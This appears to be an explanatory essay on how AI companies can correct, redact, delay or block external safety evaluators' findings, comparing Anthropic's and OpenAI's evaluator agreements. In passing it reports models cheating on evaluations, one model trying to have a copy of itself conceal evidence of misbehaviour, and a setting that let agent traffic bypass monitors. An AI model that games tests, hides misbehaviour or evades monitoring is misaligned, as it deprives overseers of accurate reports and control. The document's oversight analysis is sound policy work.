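# Who may edit AI safety evaluation findings before they reach decision makers

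## How a test result reaches the people who decide

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. A safety evaluation is such a test together with the analysis of its results. The company's own staff run many evaluations, and external evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio run others. External evaluators are people or organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. Some governments also run testing institutes.

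Decision makers then act on the findings. A finding is a result or conclusion of an evaluation, along with the evidence for it. Executives decide whether to release a model, and board members, regulators, legislators, customers and the public make their own decisions. Hardly any of them watch the test. They read a written account of it, and before it reaches them, someone may correct, cut, reword, delay or withhold what the testers wrote. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

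### From logs to a decision

In an invented example, a company has promised to add safeguards before it releases any model that can complete 30 percent of a set of 50 tasks. Each task asks the model to break into a simulated corporate network. An external evaluator runs the set on the company's new model, which completes 20 tasks, or 40 percent.

The test first produces logs, which are step-by-step records of the commands the model issued, the replies it got and sometimes its written reasoning. A program, another model or a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the marks add up to a score. That score depends heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes)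 improved performance by up to 59 percent, with scores still climbing at the larger budget. The score also depends on who reads the logs. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The evaluator then interprets the score by estimating what it implies about tasks outside the set. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74 to 89 percent. For the invented model's 20 successes in 50, a standard calculation gives an interval of about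 28 to 54 percent. The model has therefore probably crossed the 30 percent line, and a careful evaluator would keep the word "probably" because the interval starts below 30 percent.

A test score alone is not enough to judge a model's risk. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, typically ask first whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to the Forum, reviewers of that reasoning repeatedly find mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or dismissing data that doesn't support the conclusion.

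The evaluator writes all this up as a draft, which the company usually reads before publication. In this pre-publication review, the company's powers range from correcting facts to refusing consent to publish. Company staff also write their own documents, such as system cards and risk reports. A system card is the company's public report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, usually issued at the model's release. A risk report is a periodic argument about how dangerous the company's models and practices are, often with a confidential and a public version.

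Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made most of this chain public in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and the company released it with an internal review and an independent review by METR. METR (2025) had read both redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, and Anthropic and METR each revised their texts several times as a result. For a later Anthropic risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

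Brundage and colleagues recommend different versions of the report for different readers: the full report for the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, a lightly redacted one for other employees and government bodies, and a summary that the auditor attests is fair for the public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) contains a similar plan for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Under that plan, the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

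Companies have not settled on one way to handle external evaluators' findings. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked them about it, the possible answers ranged from publication without company approval, through the company's own summary, to "Findings remain internal". In embedded assessments, a newer arrangement, external evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) assumes that company staff see the full findings first, and sets out four levels of public disclosure: nothing, only a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence.

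A board member entitled to read the full report may read only the briefing that comes with it. In the hypothetical case, the board member reads one sentence before voting on release.

### Seven powers over a finding

The evaluator's original sentence is "With its safeguards off, the model completed 40 percent of the network-intrusion tasks, which probably puts it above the company's 30 percent threshold." The table shows what someone with each power could replace it with, starting with the power least able to change what the board member concludes.

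| Power | What its holder may do | What the board member reads (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Point out errors for the evaluator to fix | "With its safeguards off, the model completed 38 percent of the tasks, which probably puts it above the company's 30 percent threshold." (One task was faulty, and its success did not count.) |
| Delaying | Hold the text back for a time | The evaluator's sentence in full, three weeks after the vote |
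| Redacting | Remove specific text or figures and publish the rest | "With its safeguards off, the model completed [redacted] percent of the tasks, which [redacted]." |
| Rewording | Change how the text puts a result or conclusion | "The model failed most of the tasks, and its results are statistically consistent with a capability below the threshold." |
| Leaving a result out | Drop the finding without a trace | "Tests of biological and chemical misuse raised no new concerns." |
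| Approving | Stop publication by refusing consent | "An external evaluator tested the model before release." |
| Choosing what is tested | Set the tasks, the model version, the tools or the budget | "The model completed 12 percent of the tasks, well below the threshold." |

Correcting facts ranks lowest because an evaluator can check a claimed error against the logs. Correcting a large error can still change a number substantially. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to object, and they want the objections recorded so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them.

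How much a delay matters depends on when the vote takes place. Delay leaves the wording of a finding unchanged, but a finding that arrives after the vote cannot affect it.

A redaction leaves a visible gap if someone marks it. The evaluator can then add a materiality statement, a public note on whether the redactions affect what a reader would conclude. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has one near the top, stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, the four participating companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

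Rewording leaves no gap in the text, so a reader would need the original draft to notice the change. The altered sentence in the table is true, since the model did fail 30 of 50 tasks and the confidence interval does dip below 30 percent. It therefore matters who has editorial control, the final say over a report's conclusions, wording and emphasis. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its own public reports, whereas OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over its system cards.

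When a company omits a result altogether, nobody can dispute its wording. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to omit near misses on the grounds that nobody was harmed, even when a near miss exposed an important weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes questions about which audiences received results at each stage and about "file-drawer" risks, the risks that evaluations go unreported.

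An approval right lets its holder block a report by withholding consent. The holder may never have to refuse, because an evaluator who wants to publish has a reason to accept softer wording or cut a paragraph. An approval right can therefore give its holder most of the other rights over the report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a right, which the company justifies by confidentiality and factual accuracy. An exit clause, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, also lets a company block publication of the findings, though the public must still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. The public then knows little more than that a review took place, and Charnock and colleagues warn that readers could mistake the company's participation for evidence that its practices were adequate.

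Choosing what is tested ranks first because it happens before there is anything to edit. In the table's last row, the company supplied the model only with its safeguards on, and the evaluator reported the result honestly. The 40 percent figure never appeared in a draft, so no employee can report its removal and no later reader can find it by comparing versions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides this power into design authority, which is the power to decide what evaluators test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority never reached more than partial independence. An evaluator free to pick any task can still have too small a budget or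 receive the wrong version of the model.

There is a case for placing approval first in this ranking. SecureBio discloses which configurations of a model it received and states in its public reports when it thinks its access was insufficient. A caveat like that would make the board member wary of the 12 percent, but someone with an approval right could insist on removing the caveat too.

### Reasons for withholding, good and bad

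No serious proposal calls for publishing everything. Some tests of weapons or hacking knowledge include questions and answers that explain in detail how to carry out an attack, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would be what the Canadian department calls a step-by-step playbook for attackers. Security flaws raise the same problem. Charnock and colleagues recount that when METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's traffic around the monitors entirely. Publishing that finding before the flaw was fixed would have been reckless.

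Publishing test questions also makes them less useful, because developers may train later models on them, and high scores then mean little. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and reports only summary statistics on performance, so that companies cannot tune a model to particular tasks. Logs, incident reports and staff messages can contain personal data. Companies also have real trade secrets, and the Frontier Model Forum names training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among them.

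A more general argument for letting companies withhold information is that much of the access they give evaluators is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues accept that redaction rights, and especially an exit clause, could make companies more willing to let evaluators in. A company can also fix a problem without the finding being made public. But readers cannot judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence, and a company whose problems stay private faces no public pressure to fix them. The Canadian department's answer is to make openness the default and provide substitutes for what must stay hidden. For example, evaluators who cannot release a dataset can still explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps supply artificial examples.

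Companies also have motives for redaction that they are less likely to state in a request. A bad finding can delay a launch, put off customers or turn up in a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet release dates. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may fear the reputational and legal consequences of what evaluators uncover, and that internal documents may become open to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them. The labels "security" and "commercial sensitivity" are broad enough to cover embarrassing findings as well as sensitive details. SecureBio allows companies to identify confidential business information but not to redact results to conceal unfavourable findings.

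The invented case shows how one might tell the difference. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the 40 percent figure but could learn a good deal from the prompts that produced the successes. A company that removed the figure and left the prompts in place would have a hard time citing security as its reason.

Computing power and training details are much harder to sort, because the same fact can be both a valuable secret and evidence about risk. Suppose the invented draft also included the fact that the previous model completed 10 percent of the tasks, and that the rise to 40 percent followed a tenfold increase in training on simulated networks. A regulator would learn from this that the next model may be more dangerous, and a rival would learn how to build one and roughly how much training it would take.

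Real training systems raise the same problem. AI companies train models in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward the model for success. These environments are commercially sensitive, and a badly built one can teach a model to cheat by rewarding cheating. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators inspect a random sample on the company's premises, using company-managed devices, because such material is mainly a concern when shared in bulk. This would give evaluators, but not the public, access to the evidence. In the invented case, the evaluator could let the company remove the training figures and disclose, in a materiality statement, that the missing passage is relevant to how soon the next model might become more dangerous. The board member would then know to ask for the passage, without the rival learning the figures.

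## What contracts and company promises allow

An evaluator can add a materiality statement only if its agreement with the company allows it to say that something is missing. Most of what outsiders know about these agreements comes from announcements by companies and evaluators, contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, and people who described the negotiations to reporters.

### The promises of September 2026

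In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and proposed that every leading AI company do the same. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to be free to release their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

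Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also made a pledge about access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates it to 12 September and describes it as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Altman's pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

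Neither "without editorial control" nor "editorial independence" rules out redaction. A company without editorial control can still remove the evidence for a conclusion or ask the evaluator to wait. Amodei's promise also covered "key findings", which could mean an evaluator's main conclusions without the data behind them.

Both companies also signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the Accord as a pledge by AI companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, a company could meet the pledge by hiring an evaluator who never published anything. The Accord is therefore weaker than either chief executive's commitment. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI later presented its evaluator programme as fulfilling the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

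Amodei's essay cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as an example, has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Of these points, revocation bears most on publication. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, but an AI company that invited an evaluator in can decline to invite it back. An evaluator's promised freedom to publish is worth much less if using it means losing access.

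### OpenAI's contracts before the promises

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allowed an evaluator to use its own results for research or education only if the use was non-commercial and disclosed none of OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI had approved the publication in writing beforehand.

The definition of confidential information was very broad, covering the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not publicly released by the proposed publication date and any work the evaluator had produced using such a model. In the invented case of the network-intrusion tests, the 40 percent figure would have been the company's confidential information even though the evaluator had measured it. Releasing the model might not have changed this, because the definition also covered unreleased "versions and snapshots", and the evaluator had tested a version with its safeguards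 off, which a company would have no reason to release.

One excerpt also made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator who had signed it could not have told readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. The terms in another excerpt were looser. Confidentiality ended after two years except for trade secrets, and researchers could publish non-commercial work on any version of the technology already available to the public.

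OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on the o1 model and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular as publications it reviewed and approved. The list doesn't show how many evaluators softened a draft to get approval or never submitted one.

### The negotiations of October

On 13 October 2026 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had "sought significant control" over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. The two sides had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

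These measures would protect secrets without giving the company any power over a report's text, but they have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator with a minder in the room. A ban on working at two companies at once would also be a problem in a field with few qualified evaluators, especially if it applied to whole organisations and not just individuals.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites two people who said that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later.

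Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It acknowledged that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI responded that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

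The account of the companies' demands comes from anonymous sources, and only one of them described the change by 8 October. But in the replies Stan reports, neither company flatly denies the account. Anthropic confirms that an approval right existed for some evaluators. If OpenAI's new contracts match what it told Reuters, they are a real change from the written approval it required in 2025.

Reuters also saw a contract, but its contents are much less certain. According to Stan's summary, companies that already use this contract let evaluators make confidential details public without asking permission. Taken literally, this would give evaluators more freedom than METR has at Anthropic or Transluce has at OpenAI, since both companies can have confidential details removed. But the contract might instead let evaluators publish their conclusions without consent while protecting confidential details,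 or permit disclosure only in particular circumstances. Stan's summary is too ambiguous to be good evidence that any company has given up its redaction rights.

A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it kept the authority to require narrow redactions.

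The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Readers would rely on the evaluators' judgement for whatever they could not see.

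It is unclear how narrow redactions have to be. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the report. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with that right could remove most of a report's evidence without changing its conclusions.

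METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These rights make it harder for a company to cut evidence quietly, but a reader who wants to check the evaluator's reasoning still has to take the conclusion on trust.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In October, Anthropic named two, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. The most serious limit is Anthropic's right to sign off on reports by new firms, because it amounts to an approval right.

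Anthropic's stated reason for the approval right is that new firms are still learning how its models work. That is a reason to worry about mistakes, which a power to correct facts would address. An approval right also lets the company hold back a report that contains no errors, and it gives a new firm that hopes to earn the freedom METR enjoys a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in its first few reports. There is still some case for the approval right, because a firm that misreads an unfamiliar system could publish a false alarm or false reassurance under the label of an independent evaluation, and readers would have no way to tell.

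### Anthropic, Accenture and the question of payment

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 19 September, in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, that Accenture's staff would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic would fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

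When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that a pooled fund or government should pay for such work, and that it was paying because neither source of funding existed yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture's position fits badly with that standard. Anthropic pays it to evaluate Anthropic's models, and it uses one of those models to write software. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so losing this contract might hurt it less than it would hurt a small nonprofit, but it has built part of its business on Anthropic's product and so has more at stake than the evaluation fee. If Accenture is one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic signs off, Anthropic would both pay Accenture and approve its reports. Accenture's evaluators would then have little besides their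 professional reputation to protect an unwelcome finding.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts free access to models and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It therefore still depends on these companies for access. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer all its external assessors compensation, in cash or model credits, and never to make payment conditional on the results. Some assessors declined the compensation.

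### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays, which it calls "responsible disclosure periods". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before making it public. That reason for delay is easy to defend for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much harder to defend for a conclusion about how well the company manages its risks.

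The four assignments differ a good deal. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what the team will examine: whether training encourages models to subvert the mechanisms that control them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Apollo plans two public reports.

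METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work for OpenAI more than outside assessment. The description is fair, and it affects how to read Goodfire's publications, because an evaluator whose main task is to help engineers fix a model has less reason to insist that the public see everything.

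Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

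Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce treats the redaction clause as a restriction that could keep it from sharing its full evidence. It can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce probably cannot simply refuse these requests, because it would not need an appeals process if it could.

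The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on "models during training and internal use", so the ban covers some of the systems the programme is meant to examine. If, hypothetically, Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users in a third of tests, it could not publish that result, even with every technical detail removed. It could say that a restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers would not know how.

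OpenAI has the right to redact the public version of the findings, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive them unredacted. This is an important protection because the committee can act on a result that the public never sees. Committee members are in a much better position than customers or legislators without access to the full text.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls such rights "meta-transparency", meaning openness about what it cannot disclose. SecureBio's policy also bars redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable. This rule is good but will be difficult to enforce, because a company that wants to hide an embarrassing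 result can nearly always find confidential information in the same paragraph.

Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system during a training run. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can check the monitoring records and report any gap it finds, subject to redaction. If it finds nothing, it can publish only that OpenAI declined to attest to the claim and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

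The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be wrong and gossip is poor evidence. But it gives OpenAI a say over the information that is hardest to get from documents, and engineers know that OpenAI may learn what they told Apollo when Apollo asks it for confirmation.

### Other companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies in February and March 2026. Its terms were roughly midway between letting the companies approve the report and letting METR publish freely. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A company could therefore keep its non-public information out of the public report, but METR controlled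 the analysis and wording.

On its website, METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic as past partners in pilots of such risk assessments. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. An evaluator working this way doesn't need anyone's consent to publish, but can't see internal monitoring, training records or unreleased models.

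### The terms side by side

The table lists the main terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with METR's four-company exercise for comparison. A dash means there is no confirmed term.

| Arrangement | What the company may cut | Delay | Company approval of the report | May the evaluator disclose cuts? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts as published in 2025 | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Until OpenAI approves in writing | Required | — | OpenAI offers payment; some evaluators decline |
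| METR's four-company exercise, early 2026 | Non-public information | — | Only for the disclosure of non-public information | Yes; METR published a materiality statement | METR takes no payment |
| Anthropic with METR | Any non-public information | — | No veto | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | METR takes no payment |
| Anthropic with new firms, according to Stan | Whatever it will not sign off | Until Anthropic signs off | Required | — | Anthropic, in Accenture's case |
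| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request one; length — | No | Yes, and their effect on conclusions | — |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request one; length — | No; Transluce has editorial control | Yes, if they meaningfully affected conclusions | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

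On paper, the biggest change between 2025 and late 2026 is in companies' rights to approve publication. OpenAI used to require its written approval for every publication and now has a right to ask for cuts, while Anthropic clearly promised METR that it would have no veto. The permitted reasons for cuts have narrowed much less. "Non-public information" is hardly a tighter category than "confidential information", and only Apollo's terms expressly rule out cuts made for a particular motive.

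The missing lengths in the delay column are a practical weakness, because a six-month delay gives a company much more power than a two-week delay when it releases new models several times a year. Unless a contract limits the delay, a company that no longer has an approval right could get much the same result by asking for more time.

### Altman's pledge and the criticism of OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's November announcement drew criticism mainly over access. AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to the company's Slack. Apollo could speak freely only with employees OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached its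 team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator that reads only the documents it has asked for may never learn that a more revealing one exists. The company therefore holds a milder form of the power to choose what is tested, and a right to publish cannot make up for that.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

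The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the programme because he considers the evaluators credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman described, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

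OpenAI has come closer to keeping its other promise, editorial independence. Transluce controls its own text, and both Transluce and Apollo can tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. The clearest exception to that independence is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

### Disputes over what the terms mean

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 5 December 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety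 Pilot*, 2026).

Apollo's announcement had listed four areas of work, from training to internal deployment, under "scoped rules of access". Apollo can argue that four areas cannot fit inside one part of one model's training, and OpenAI can argue that "scoped" means it did not agree to unlimited access. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken a term or is reading a vague one in its own favour. They know about the dispute because Apollo was free to discuss the limits on its work. An evaluator bound by the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts could not have discussed them.

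A contract can show that a company may narrow an assessment or cut a report, but not how often or how heavily it will do so. Anthropic's October terms gave METR the right to publish without a veto and gave Anthropic the right to redact. No one could have predicted from those terms that, in the assessment published three weeks later, Anthropic would remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

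## What outside evaluators say about edits to their reports

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR asked readers not to treat its early work as auditing. It described its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not amount to meaningful oversight. METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. It also did not yet have formal access arrangements with them. A company could therefore withhold a finding it disliked instead of editing it.

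METR has since published much more, often with a note on how the company reviewed the text. These notes are some of the only direct evidence of how companies use their powers over a report. But METR depended on the same companies for access when it wrote them, and in several cases the company had to approve the document containing the note.

### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it disclosed in a "note on independence" that OpenAI had reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had cut: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review reasonable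 for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

None of the three items is a test result, so Sato's statement is plausible. But the checklist matters more than the other two. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The exact wording of such answers matters, because "we know of no evidence that the model hides its abilities" is a much weaker assurance than "we looked for such evidence and found none". A reader who gets only a summary may not be able to tell which one the company gave.

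In November 2025 METR published a table summarising OpenAI's assurances about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and said it had not verified them. METR judged the risk low partly because it expected OpenAI's models to stay below a 20-hour time horizon for the next six months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. One row of the table covers whether the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit were reasonable. Its only entry is that OpenAI shared confidential information related to them, so readers can't tell how strongly that information supported the limit.

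OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve that report. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but a communications department looks after a company's public image. Its involvement suggests that the review could extend beyond secrets, although METR's note contains no evidence that it did.

The most specific cut on record is one that OpenAI requested in a review by METR (2025). Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One urgent recommendation was that OpenAI set clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework treats a model as seriously dangerous. In describing OpenAI's response, METR referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an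 earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed it and disclosed the removal as the only material edit.

In the published review, METR still said that OpenAI had released no clear criteria and would not share the "internal pre-registered thresholds" it claimed to have. METR marked the recommendation as only partly addressed. But the cut removed evidence of how OpenAI's text had changed between the draft and the published paper, so outsiders can't tell whether the differences were trivial or embarrassing. OpenAI's reason for the cut applied to everything in the draft, whether or not a rival or an attacker could have used it.

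METR's fullest account of OpenAI's approval right is in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and would not cover conclusions about safety. METR said it had made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and no other changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right, METR said, to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR wrote, the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

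The published evaluation included unfavourable findings. METR caught Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The cheating made Sol's ability very hard to measure. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR also wrote that OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

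OpenAI let METR publish all of this, though it could have tried to keep much of it out, which is some evidence that it kept to the informal understanding. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a report that threatened a launch, because METR concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR did not recommend against release in any of these four cases, so there has been no public test of how a company would use its approval right on a report that did.

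### The four-company report

METR negotiated better terms for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could withhold their non-public information but could not veto the report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR had also told each company that it could leave for any reason before it approved the use of its non-public information, and that METR would not announce its departure. The company with the worst private report would have had the strongest reason to leave. Readers therefore can't treat the four companies as a fair sample of the industry, or be sure from the list of names that no fifth company joined and then dropped out.

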